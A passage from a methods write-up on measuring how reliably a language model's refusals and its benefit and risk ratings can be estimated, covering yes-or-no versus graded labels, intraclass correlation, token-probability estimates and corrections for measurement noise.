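A refusal rate from five samples correlates slightly better with the model's true refusal probability, p, than a majority label from unlimited samples does. Sampling noise shrinks toward zero as the number of samples grows, but more samples can't recover the information lost by converting the rate to a yes-or-no label.

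The 0.90 is the average distance from the midpoint divided by the standard deviation. This ratio equals the correlation between a variable and its two-way split when the distribution is symmetric and the cut is at its midpoint. For Beta(0.5, 0.5), the average distance is 0.318 and the standard deviation is 0.354, which gives 0.90. The ratio is highest when most values lie near the two ends, so it is lower for Beta(2, 2), at 0.84, and for a normal distribution, at 0.80.

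The figure for the normal distribution is well known in psychology, where researchers often split people into high and low scorers. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that splitting one of two normal variables at the mean multiplies their correlation by 0.798. A study that needs 84 cases without the split to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 would need 133 with it. Splitting the variable one standard deviation from the mean lowers the factor to 0.66.

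Off-center cutoffs also weaken the correlation for refusal labels. Suppose a researcher counts a request as refused only if the model refuses it more than 90 percent of the time. In the invented study, that label would correlate with p at 0.67 even with unlimited samples, lower than the 0.71 from one random response.

Cohen distinguishes this loss from random measurement error, whereas the textbook chapter *Artificial Dichotomization* describes it as measurement error that arises even when the original measure is perfectly reliable. Cohen's distinction is more useful for planning a study because repeating the measurement reveals only random error. A majority label from unlimited samples would be the same every time, so its test-retest reliability would be 1, although its correlation with p is only 0.90. Correcting for unreliability would not correct for this loss.

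The majority label can also depend on an arbitrary decision about how to count partial answers. In Larsen's data, one request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers. With three labels, "refuse" is the most common. If partial answers count as compliance, the result is a tie, and if they count as refusals, there are 17 refusals out of 20. The refusal rate also changes, from 0.50 to 0.85, but a rate of 0.50 at least shows that the request is borderline.

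### Thresholds inside the judge

Information can also be lost before the researcher combines any samples, when a judge that could score each response on a scale from full refusal to full help reports only "refuse" or "comply". MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, simulated a similar reduction to two labels with 10,000 normally distributed scores. Splitting the scores at the median lowered their reliability from 0.80 to about 0.60, or from 0.90 to 0.72.

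In these figures, a case's target value is the chance that its score will fall above the cut, which corresponds to the refusal probability here. MacCallum and colleagues also compared the labels with the original graded target, and the 0.80 fell to 0.51. A study of how much help the model gives therefore loses more from yes-or-no labels than a study of whether it refuses.

MacCallum and colleagues accept splitting a numeric variable into two groups in rare cases, including when many of its values are at one extreme. In counts of cigarettes smoked per day, for example, zero marks off a separate group of nonsmokers. Refusal rates on a mixed list may look similar, with many harmless requests that the model never refuses. An "ever refused" label would then have a clear meaning, but it would still discard the differences among the requests that the model sometimes refuses, and with few samples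 per request it would miss some of those requests.

### When these losses carry over to the ratings

The correlations so far have been between a refusal measure and p. The study is meant to measure the correlation between a refusal measure and ratings, and the two kinds of loss apply to that correlation under different conditions.

For a refusal rate, the chance errors in the labels must be unrelated to the ratings once p is known. Such errors leave the covariance unchanged on average, so the relationship between ratings and p can have any shape. With noise-free ratings, drawing five samples per request instead of one would raise the correlation in the invented study from 0.49 (0.70 × 0.71) to 0.64 (0.70 × 0.91).

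A majority label also requires a straight-line relationship. The average expected rating must change by the same amount for every equal step in p. If so,

correlation(rating, majority label) = correlation(rating, p) × correlation(p, majority label)

For unlimited samples this gives 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 in the invented study.

If the relationship between the ratings and p isn't a straight line, the factor of 0.90 can be too low or too high. For example, if the model gives a risk rating of 8 to every request it refuses more than half the time and 3 to every other request, the ratings correlate with p at 0.90 and with the majority label at 1.00, so the split raises the correlation. If the model instead gives the 8 only to requests it refuses more than 90 percent of the time, the correlation with p is 0.67. Multiplying by 0.90 gives 0.60 for the majority label, but the actual correlation is 0.51.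 Something like the second pattern is plausible because risk ratings can keep rising after the refusal probability has almost reached 1. A scatterplot of mean ratings against refusal rates will usually show a strong bend.

Cohen acknowledges that splitting a variable into two categories can raise a correlation when the relationship resembles a step, but recommends modeling the curve instead. The increase may also be due to chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 200 cases from a normal population with a true correlation of 0.30. Splitting lowers the correlation in the population, but it raised the correlation in 776 of the samples. With 50 cases per sample, it did so in 2,430. A researcher who tries both versions and reports the higher correlation will sometimes mistake a chance increase for a better measure.

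Some studies also split the ratings, to report how often the model answers requests it rates "high risk". If both variables are normal and cut at their means, the correlation becomes 2/π times the arcsine of its original value, so 0.70 falls to 0.49. MacCallum and colleagues gave this result as a correction to Cohen, who had assumed that the second split multiplies the correlation by 0.80 again, which would reduce it to 0.45. The practical advice is still to use a table of counts for illustration and compute the correlation from the original values.

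### Estimating reliability from repeated labels

We can't determine the reliability of the labels from one response per request. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 requests. It might always refuse those 100 and never refuse the others, which would make the reliability 1, or it might refuse every request with probability one half, which would make it 0. Both cases would produce the same kind of data, so telling them apart requires repeated samples or an outside assumption.

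Two responses per request are enough to estimate the reliability of a single label. In the invented study, we would expect the model to refuse 75 requests twice, answer 75 twice, and give one of each for the other 50. The two labels would then agree for 75 percent of requests. Agreement by chance would be 50 percent, so the reliability of one label is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

With more samples, the researcher can use the one-way intraclass correlation, which compares variation between requests with variation within them. Li and Ni give the calculation in terms of two quantities:

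- The within-request mean square is the variance of the labels around their own request's refusal rate, averaged over requests. When calculating each request's variance, the researcher divides by n − 1.
- The between-request mean square is n times the variance of the refusal rates across requests.

The reliability of the refusal rate is 1 minus the within-request mean square divided by the between-request mean square. For the counts above, these are 0.125 and 0.377, so a two-sample refusal rate has a reliability of 0.67. This matches n/(n + M) with n = 2 and M = 1. Solving for M and putting it back into the formula with a different n gives the reliability for any other number of samples, a conversion known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Li and Ni stress that a correction must use the reliability for the number of replicates behind the measure. When correlating five-sample refusal rates with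 ratings, the right reliability for the refusal rates is 0.83, and using the single-label value of 0.50 would overcorrect.

In the invented study, which has two samples for each of 200 independent requests, the reliability estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. The standard error rises to about 0.14 on the list that the model refuses 95 percent of the time, because the estimate then depends on a few requests with mixed or compliant labels. The estimate can be negative when requests barely differ. Li and Ni obtained values as low as −0.06 for scores of how difficult images are for a classifier. If the estimate is negative, the researcher has found no consistent differences between requests and has nothing to correct. Sampling the same requests more times would make the estimate more precise, but the researcher could use those samples on more requests instead.

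The formula n/(n + M) holds for any distribution of refusal probabilities, because it uses only Var(p) and E(p(1 − p)). The beta distribution matters for quantities that depend on where requests lie relative to a cut, such as the 0.90 for the majority label. Wilcox, in *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test*, used real data from pass-fail tests and found that the beta-binomial model, which combines beta-distributed probabilities with coin-toss errors, sometimes fit poorly enough to seriously distort the reliability estimate. The model could also produce impossible parameter values. Lord (1964), in *True-Score Theory*, had more success with a beta distribution that has four parameters instead of two, which fit most of the score distributions in the study.

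The two-parameter version could fit refusal data poorly if many requests have a refusal probability of almost exactly 0 or 1, but it is still much safer than assuming that all requests of one kind share the same probability. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared the two assumptions for repeated judgments by language models. The study estimated how often a model accepted something it should have rejected, and checked the intervals for those estimates against human labels. The interval contained the human-based value in none of 42 settings when it assumed a single shared probability, and in 31 when it assumed beta-distributed probabilities. The shared-probability intervals were too narrow because they treated each repeated judgment of the same item as new information about the whole set.

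Reliability also depends on the scale of the numbers being correlated. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 05* (2026) warns that changing the score scale can change reliability results markedly, especially if the conversion is nonlinear. A researcher who converts refusal rates to majority labels, ranks or log odds therefore has to estimate reliability again on the new scale.

### Using token probabilities in place of samples

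Some interfaces return the model's probabilities for possible next tokens. A researcher can send a request once and add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry". The sum has no sampling noise, and it preserves the difference between a probability of 0.55 and one of 0.99, which a yes-or-no label discards. One call can replace many sampled responses if the opening determines whether the model refuses, as it usually does when the model answers without reasoning first.

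The sum is still the probability that a response opens in a certain way, while a refusal label describes the whole response. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I would start with the hinges". A response can also open with an apology and then give the instructions, or open with "Sure" and give nothing useful. The probabilities must also be calculated at the temperature used in the study.

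The sum hardly changes when the researcher repeats the call, so its test-retest reliability is close to 1. But reliability doesn't measure how well the sum tracks the refusal probability. If some topics produce apologetic answers that still help, the sum will be wrong in the same way every time, and a correction based on reliability won't remove that error. To detect it, the researcher has to compare the sum with refusal rates from ordinary samples on part of the list.

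Reading token probabilities saves even less sampling in a reasoning model, because the probability of "Sorry" after one reasoning text applies only to that text. In a model such as GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning nearly always determines whether it refuses, that probability would usually be close to 0 or 1, so a researcher would learn little more from it than from a single refusal label. The researcher would still need to generate many reasoning texts.

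For a model that answers directly, combining the two methods avoids most of these problems. The refusal probability is the sum, over all openings, of each opening's probability times the chance of a refusal after it. The interface gives the opening probabilities exactly, and the researcher estimates the chance of a refusal after each opening by sampling continuations. Suppose a response can open only with "I", which has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a refusal 95 percent of the time, or with "Here", which has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a refusal 5 percent of the time. The refusal probability is 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59. Estimating it from two ordinary samples gives a noise variance of 0.121, while sampling one continuation from each opening gives 0.025. The judge still labels complete responses, so a response that apologizes and then helps counts as compliance.

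## The reliability of a model's benefit and risk ratings

A refusal label can only be 0 or 1, so a request's refusal probability determines how noisy its labels are. Ratings, however, can have the same expected value but different amounts of noise. If a request has an expected risk rating of 5, the model might answer 5 every time, or 2 half the time and 8 the other half. To measure this noise, the researcher has to ask for the same rating more than once or look at the probabilities the model assigns to each possible rating.

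### Repeating the rating prompt

To estimate test-retest reliability, the researcher sends the same rating prompt K times for each request, each time in a fresh context. Suppose a model rates the risk of four requests three times each, with these made-up results.

| Request | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen a kitchen knife | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Open a door lock without the key | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 |
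| Get into another person's phone | 5, 5, 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Forge a doctor's signature | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 |

As with the refusal labels, each variance uses K − 1 as its divisor. The reliability follows in four steps:

1. The within-request mean square is the average of the four variances, (0 + 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1. It estimates the noise variance of one rating.
2. The four means have a variance of 13/3 around their overall mean of 5.5. Multiplying by K gives the between-request mean square, 13.
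3. Noise contributes to the differences between the means too, so the estimated target variance is (13 − 1)/3 = 4.
4. The reliability of one rating is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80.

With B for the between-request mean square and W for the within-request mean square, this becomes

reliability of one rating = (B − W) / (B + (K − 1)W)

This is the one-way intraclass correlation again, now for a single rating. It is "one-way" because it groups the ratings only by request. The second rating of the knife request isn't paired with the second rating of the phone request, so the order of the repeats doesn't matter.

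The result equals the 0.80 assumed in the invented study, but four requests are far too few for a useful estimate. If the ratings are roughly normal, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.98. With 200 requests rated twice each, the standard error would be about 0.03. The intraclass correlation also averages over requests with different amounts of noise. In the table, all the noise comes from the two middle requests. The researcher should do the calculation separately for benefit and risk, because one may be noisier than the other.

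Rating many requests in one conversation would add another source of variation, the order of the requests. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models personality questionnaires with the questions in 250 different orders. They mostly used temperature 0 and usually kept the earlier questions and answers in the context. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rating each request in a fresh context removes this effect of order. The researcher should also turn off any caching that returns stored answers to repeated prompts, because cached answers would match perfectly whatever the model's true reliability.

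### Averaging several ratings

The Spearman–Brown formula works for ratings as it does for refusal rates. If one rating has a reliability of r, then for K ratings

reliability of the mean = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

In the invented study, the mean of five ratings has a reliability of 5 × 0.80/(1 + 4 × 0.80) = 4/4.2, or 0.95. Two ratings would give 0.89 and ten would give 0.98, so most of the gain in reliability comes from the first few repeats.

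If the refusal probabilities were known exactly and the true correlation were 0.70, the observed correlation would be about 0.63 with one rating per request and 0.68 with five. Noise in the refusal labels has a larger effect. With noise-free ratings, going from one response sample to five raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.64. A researcher who can make only a few more calls should use them for response samples first. But a rating may take only a few tokens while a response can take hundreds, so it is often practical to repeat the ratings as well.

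### New wordings and later dates

High test-retest reliability shows only that the model gives similar ratings when it gets the same prompt again under the same conditions. Lin distinguishes this from parallel-forms reliability, the consistency of scores across different wordings of the same question. A researcher may also want to know whether the ratings would be the same some weeks later, when the provider may have changed the model.

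At temperature 0, a model's ratings can have perfect test-retest reliability and still depend on the prompt's wording. Suppose the prompt "Rate the risk of answering this request from 1 to 10" always produces ratings of 2, 4 and 7 for three requests. The prompt "From 1 to 10, how risky is it to answer this request?" might always produce 4, 6 and 9. Every rating is 2 higher, so the correlation with refusal rates is the same. But if the second prompt always produced 2, 6 and 5 instead, the order of the requests would change, and the correlation probably would too. Repeating the first prompt would not reveal either change, because it would produce 2, 4 and 7 every time.

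Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. Lin describes a study by Oh and Demberg in which renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier research had found in GPT models. Tosato and colleagues found that rewording questions significantly increased the variation in answers from the four largest models they tested this way, but had no significant effect on the 19 smaller ones.

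Rewording a prompt is a fair test of reliability only if the model is still asked for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires all versions of a prompt to have the same task, answer format and reasoning level. Replacing "risk" with "harm to other people", or a 1-to-10 scale with a 1-to-5 scale, produces a different measure.

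The evidence on whether a model's answers stay stable over time is mixed and mostly concerns old models. Lin cites research showing that GPT-4's answers to identical prompts could change substantially within months. Lin also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire remained stable for about four months, across two versions of the model.

A researcher can check for such changes by rating the same requests again at the end of the study. In the invented study, two sets of five-rating means should correlate at about 0.95 if the model hasn't changed, because the expected correlation between two equally reliable measurements of the same thing equals their reliability. A clearly lower correlation would suggest that the expected ratings have changed, and the researcher should then analyze the ratings from the two dates separately.

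### Separating the effects of wording and chance

Generalizability theory extends the intraclass correlation to several sources of variation at once. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses it to divide the variance of essay scores into seven parts, which come from students, tasks, raters and their combinations. A study in which a model rates every request several times under several wordings needs only four:

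- Request variance comes from differences between requests after averaging over all wordings and repeats.
- Wording variance comes from wordings that raise or lower the ratings of all requests equally.
- Request-by-wording variance comes from wordings that affect some requests more than others.
- Repeat variance is the noise that remains when both the request and the wording stay the same.

Wording variance doesn't affect the correlation if every request gets the same wordings, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. If the study uses V wordings and repeats each one K times, the reliability that matters for the correlation is

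request variance / [request variance + request-by-wording variance/V + repeat variance/(V × K)]

In the invented study, the rating prompt is fixed, and differences between requests account for 80 percent of the variance in single ratings. Suppose that 12 of those 80 percentage points are specific to the prompt's wording and the other 68 would remain under any equivalent wording. The table shows the reliability for a claim about this one prompt and for a claim about risk ratings under any equivalent wording.

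| Ratings of each request | For this prompt | For any equivalent wording |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, once | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| One wording, five times | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| One wording, unlimited repeats | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Five wordings, once each | Not applicable | 0.91 |

For the broader claim, five wordings used once each are better than unlimited repeats of one wording, because they reduce both wording-specific differences and sampling noise, while repeats reduce only the noise. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which measures how often language models recommend particular brands, uses a similar formula to decide whether a study needs more repeats or more models.

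The researcher can estimate all four parts by running a pilot study with several wordings and at least two repeats of each. The variance among repeats of the same request and wording gives the repeat variance. A mixed-effects model, which estimates several sources of variance together, can then separate the other three. Without repeats, the researcher can't separate the request-by-wording variance from the repeat variance.

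Some published coefficients count the wording variance as error, so they can understate the reliability relevant to a correlation. The average of 0.865 mentioned earlier, for example, comes from a simulation in which each wording changed all the scores by the same amount, so the choice of wording would not have weakened a correlation at all. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports this simulation, in which estimates of the coefficient from three wordings were imprecise, with 90 percent of them between 0.67 and 0.99. The request-by-wording variance is easier to estimate because every request provides information about it, although three wordings may not represent all the wordings a researcher could have chosen.

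Results for benchmark averages can't fill this gap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applied generalizability theory to safety verdicts on 141 responses. The choice of judge model contributed 44 percent of the variance in the average verdict, while prompt wording and repeat noise each contributed less than 0.5 percent. Repeat noise was large for individual responses, but averaging had almost removed it.

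### Coarse scales and repeated values

Models often use only part of a rating scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes LLM scores as "heaped", and *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) explains that they cluster around a few values. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded law exam essays on a scale with half-point steps, and all 15 of the scores that the study compared with other graders' scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. The written justifications were still coherent legal analyses, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

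When a model's ratings heap on a few values, their reliability can overstate how useful they are. If a model gives a 7 to every moderately risky request, a second round of ratings will match the first, but the ratings contain no information about how the model would rank those requests by risk. Reducing refusal rates to majority labels loses information in the same way. The heaping is visible in a histogram of the ratings but not in a reliability coefficient.

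Repeated ratings can recover some of the lost information if the model's answers vary. Suppose a model answers only 3 or 8, and it answers 8 20 percent of the time for one request and 60 percent of the time for another. The expected ratings are 4 and 6, and the means of many repeats will approach them. Repeats at temperature 0 would not help, because the model would always give the more likely answer.

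The choice of scale also affects the ratings. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. The scales differed in their number of points and in whether they included decimals or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved scores by about 10 percent of the scale's range on average and moved about 20 percent of texts into a different third of the scale. Detailed scoring instructions didn't reduce the effect.

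Part of that movement must be sampling noise, because the models would also have given somewhat different scores if asked twice on the same scale. In the table of four requests, two ratings of the same request on the same scale differ by 0.83 points on average, or 9 percent of the range from 1 to 10. A researcher comparing scales therefore needs repeated ratings on each one.

Jo and colleagues found the largest effects for toxicity, particularly when the scale included negative numbers. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, while political leaning and sentiment each have two opposite ends. Risk is more like toxicity, and it is unclear what a negative risk would mean, so a scale from −5 to 5 seems a poor choice. There is less evidence on how many points the scale should have. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that models agreed most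 closely with people on the 0–5 scale, but agreement with people is different from test-retest reliability.

### Expected ratings from token probabilities

Where an interface returns token probabilities, the researcher can replace repeated ratings with a calculation, multiplying each possible answer by its probability and adding the results. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, did this with the three most likely tokens when they asked GPT models to rate metaphors. For the familiarity of "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer 2 a probability of 0.768, the answer 3 a probability of 0.195 and the answer 1 a probability of 0.037. The expected rating is

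2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

At temperature 0, the model would have answered 2. The weighted average preserves small differences between items that would otherwise get the same whole number, which also reduces heaping. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* found that asking a model directly for a score can work as well as or better than having it compare texts in pairs, but only with such a weighted average.

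The same probabilities give the noise variance of a single sampled rating, which is 0.21 for this metaphor. One call per item is therefore enough to estimate reliability. The target variance is the variance of the expected ratings across items, and the noise variance is the average of these single-rating variances across items.

As with refusals, the probabilities must match the study's temperature. If the figures above apply at temperature 1, the expected rating at temperature 0.5 is 2.06, because the lower temperature makes a rating of 2 more likely. On a scale from 1 to 10, the researcher also has to check how the model tokenizes "10". Some models split it into two tokens, in which case the probability of "1" as the first token covers ratings of both 1 and 10.

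The method is harder to use if the model gives two ratings in one context, as in the study described here. Suppose it rates benefit first and is equally likely to answer 3 or 7. Its expected risk rating is 8 after a 3 and 4 after a 7. The expected risk rating for the request is therefore 6, but the probabilities from one call give either 8 or 4. The researcher has to average over the possible benefit ratings or ask for risk in a separate context, which changes the rating prompt. Written reasoning before the rating causes the same problem, and there are far more possible texts to average over.

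### Measured reliabilities

Mangiaterra and colleagues measured the test-retest reliability of language models' ratings of 687 English and Italian metaphors by collecting the ratings in two separate sessions. They used three models through the API and also used one of them, GPT-4o mini, through the ChatGPT website. The table shows the correlations between sessions for GPT-4o mini.

| Rating | API | ChatGPT website |
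|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, English | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Familiarity, Italian | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Imageability, English | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Imageability, Italian | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensibility, English | 0.99 | 0.91 |

All the API correlations for the other two models were at least 0.97, but the API ratings were weighted averages at temperature 0, so they contained almost no sampling noise. The website offers neither a temperature setting nor token probabilities. The website's lower correlations are probably closer to what a researcher would get from single sampled ratings, though other differences between the website and the API may also have lowered them. The study dates from June 2025 and its models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

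Reliable ratings didn't always agree with people's. GPT-3.5 Turbo's familiarity ratings of Italian metaphors correlated at 0.98 between sessions but at only 0.20 with human ratings. GPT-4o mini's familiarity ratings from the API predicted how quickly people judged whether a metaphor made sense, while its noisier ratings from the website did not.

More recent models have also given consistent scores to longer texts. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), language models scored each of 18 transcripts of simulated counseling sessions three times. The reliability of a single score was 0.85 for GPT-5.5, 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.94 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging three scores raised the reliability to 0.94 for GPT-5.5 and 0.98 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These estimates are rough because they come from only 18 transcripts. The confidence interval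 for the reliability of a single GPT-5.5 score runs from 0.71 to 0.94.

The closest evidence on risk comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), in which four models judged how well chatbots handled conversations about suicide. Over five runs, each model's agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98, while agreement between models was 0.78. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 models rate the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations from 1 to 5. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts the reliability of using one model's rating in place of another's at about 0.6. Ratings from a cheaper model are therefore a poor substitute for ratings from the model whose refusals are being studied.

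There seems to be no published test-retest reliability for ratings of the benefit or risk of user requests. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) used a similar design to a test-retest study. It asked models to rate the risk of activities, such as taking questionable tax deductions, from 1 to 7, ten times each at temperature 0.7, and averaged the answers. The repeated answers could be used to calculate an intraclass correlation, but the activities are things a person might do, and requests to a language model may be easier or harder to rate consistently.

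Researchers can't safely reuse a reliability estimate from another task. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, found that reliability varies with what the test measures, its format, the prompt and the model. Rating each of 200 requests a second time takes only 200 more short calls and gives a reliability estimate for the model, prompt and requests in the study.

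## Correcting the correlation for noise in both measures

Noise in the ratings and refusal labels shrinks their correlation by a factor that depends only on the two reliabilities. A researcher who has estimated both reliabilities can divide by that factor to estimate the true correlation. This works well when the reliabilities are high and precisely estimated, but when they are low, the result can be far above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

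### Spearman's formula

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the correction in 1904. It follows in three steps from the measurement model:

1. If the noise in the ratings is independent of the noise in the refusal rates, the covariance of the observed values equals, on average, the covariance of the expected ratings and refusal probabilities.
2. Reliability is target variance divided by total variance, so the standard deviation of each observed measure is the standard deviation of its target divided by the square root of its reliability.
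3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of refusal rates)

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction. The table applies it to two versions of the invented study.

| Ratings and responses per request | Reliability of ratings | Reliability of refusal rates | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
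|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rating, 1 response | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 5 ratings, 10 responses | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Two teams with these designs would seem to disagree about the model, but after the correction their results would match, apart from sampling error.

Li and Ni list three assumptions behind the formula. First, the noise must average to zero for every request, which is true of a refusal rate by definition. Second, the errors in the two measures must be independent, which is plausible for random draws in separate contexts. Third, no replicate may shift the scores of all requests together. For example, if each repeat of the ratings used a different wording, a one-way intraclass correlation would include any resulting shifts in the noise, and dividing by it would overcorrect the correlation.

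The formula requires reliabilities from the same model, settings and list of requests as the correlation. The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed, and its amount can vary between requests.

### Dividing by the wrong reliability

Suppose the researcher has one rating and one label per request and borrows a label reliability of 0.30 from a study of other requests, when the correct value is 0.50. The corrected correlation is then 0.44/√(0.80 × 0.30) = 0.90. This result looks plausible, but it makes a moderately strong relationship appear nearly perfect. Overestimating the reliability as 0.70 would distort the result less, giving 0.59.

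Another mistake is to correlate averages of several samples but correct the result using the reliabilities of single samples. For five ratings and ten responses, this gives 0.65/√(0.80 × 0.50) = 1.03. The researcher would notice the error because a correlation can't exceed 1. But if the true correlation were 0.50, the same mistake would give 0.74, which is plausible enough to go unnoticed.

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) makes a calculation of this kind for two measures of attention heads, which are components of a neural network. It took each measure on two halves of its data and correlated the averages of the halves, but divided by the reliabilities of a single half, so it describes the result as "a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate". If both measures had a half-sample reliability of 0.50, the averages would have a reliability of 0.67, and the adjusted correlation would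 be a third too large.

### Impossible correlations in real data

The correction can fail even when the researcher uses the right reliabilities, because they are only estimates. Li and Ni show this with two scores for how difficult an image is for a classifier: the size of the classifier's error early in training, and how much its probability for the correct answer fluctuates during training. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and about 500 training images in each. For each class, they averaged each score over two training runs with different seeds, correlated the averages across images and applied Spearman's formula.

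In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1. The most extreme value was about 24,000, probably because Li and Ni replaced any product of reliabilities below one billionth with one billionth so that the division was always possible.

Low reliability only partly explains the impossible values. A loose significance test failed to distinguish one of the reliabilities from zero in only three classes, so at least 67 of the impossible values came from classes that passed the test. Both scores also came from the same two training runs, and across the whole collection the errors of scores from the same run correlated at 0.28. Shared errors increase the observed correlation, which makes an impossible value more likely.

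Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the corrected correlation is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs, counting only the cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive. The squared corrected value is at least the squared observed correlation divided by one of the estimated reliabilities. That estimate might fall between 0.01 and 0.02, between 0.005 and 0.01, and so on toward zero. Each range is half as wide as the one before, so the chance of landing in it roughly halves, but the result of dividing by the estimate doubles. Each range therefore adds about the same amount to the average squared value, and there are infinitely many ranges. The proof doesn't assume normal noise, but it does require that, for given target values, the observed correlation is independent of the reliability estimates, and that the chance of an estimate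 falling in any small interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width.

That chance shrinks exponentially as the number of requests grows. With two response samples per request in the invented study, the estimated label reliability would be about eight standard errors above zero, so in practice the researcher would never see an extreme value, even though the mean squared error may be infinite in theory. With only 30 requests that the model nearly always refuses, extreme values would be a real danger.

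### A rule for deciding whether to correct

Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then corrects slightly less than Spearman's formula would. In terms of requests, it has six steps:

1. Compute the observed correlation, if possible from different replicates than the ones used for the reliabilities.
2. For each measure, divide the between-request mean square by the within-request mean square. If the requests didn't differ at all, this ratio would exceed a critical value, taken from the F distribution, only 10 percent of the time. If either ratio is below its critical value, stop and report the observed correlation, with a note that it is uncorrected.
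3. Calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability, 1 − (1 − reliability)/q. Here q is the critical value from the F distribution with its two degrees of freedom swapped. With normal noise, the true reliability is at or below this bound 90 percent of the time.
4. Compute the rank correlation across requests between the variance of a request's replicates and their mean. If it is above 0.5 or below −0.5, the noise depends strongly on the score. In that case, calculate another upper bound by resampling the requests 400 times, and use the larger of the two.
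5. If the observed correlation averages a different number of replicates than the reliabilities do, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
6. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut any result beyond 1 or −1 back to that limit.

Suppose the invented study had two ratings and two responses per request. The observed correlation would be 0.54. The ratios in step 2 would be 9 for the ratings and 3 for the labels, both far above the critical value of about 1.2. The upper bounds on reliability would be 0.91 for the ratings and 0.72 for the labels, compared with true reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.67. The rule would give a corrected correlation of 0.67, slightly below the true 0.70. With five ratings and ten responses per request, it would give 0.69.

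Li and Ni tested the rule on simulated data with three replicates per unit. Both measures had a reliability of only 0.20 after averaging. The table shows the mean squared error of three estimates, including the one from Spearman's formula with impossible values cut back to 1 or −1.

| Units | True correlation | Uncorrected | Spearman's formula, cut back | Li and Ni's rule | Runs the rule left uncorrected |
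|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |

With 50 units, the rule was no better than making no correction, because it usually left the correlation uncorrected. With 500 units, it reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.048, or from about 0.32 to 0.22 after taking the square root to put the error on the same scale as the correlation. Nearly all of the uncorrected error was bias. Noise shrank the true correlation of 0.4 to 0.08, and adding units only made the estimate of 0.08 more precise.

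In the last row, where the true correlation was 0.8, leaving the observed correlation uncorrected out of caution caused a large error. Another method, which uses simulation to choose a minimum value for the reliabilities, had an error of only 0.29. Li and Ni don't claim that their rule is the best possible.

Conditions in these simulations are far less favorable than in the invented study, where even single measurements have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50. In that study, the rule and Spearman's formula give nearly the same answer. The rule is most useful for small studies and for lists on which refusal probabilities barely vary.

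### Does the rule suit refusal labels?

The confidence bounds in step 3 assume normal noise with the same variance for every request, and refusal labels meet neither condition. Li and Ni compared normal and beta-binomial models on right-or-wrong answers from 15 language models, and the estimated reliabilities differed by less than 0.05 for 14 of the language models. This supports using the intraclass correlation on yes-or-no data, but it doesn't show that the confidence bounds are accurate for such data. The following assessment is an inference from the formulas, not a published result.

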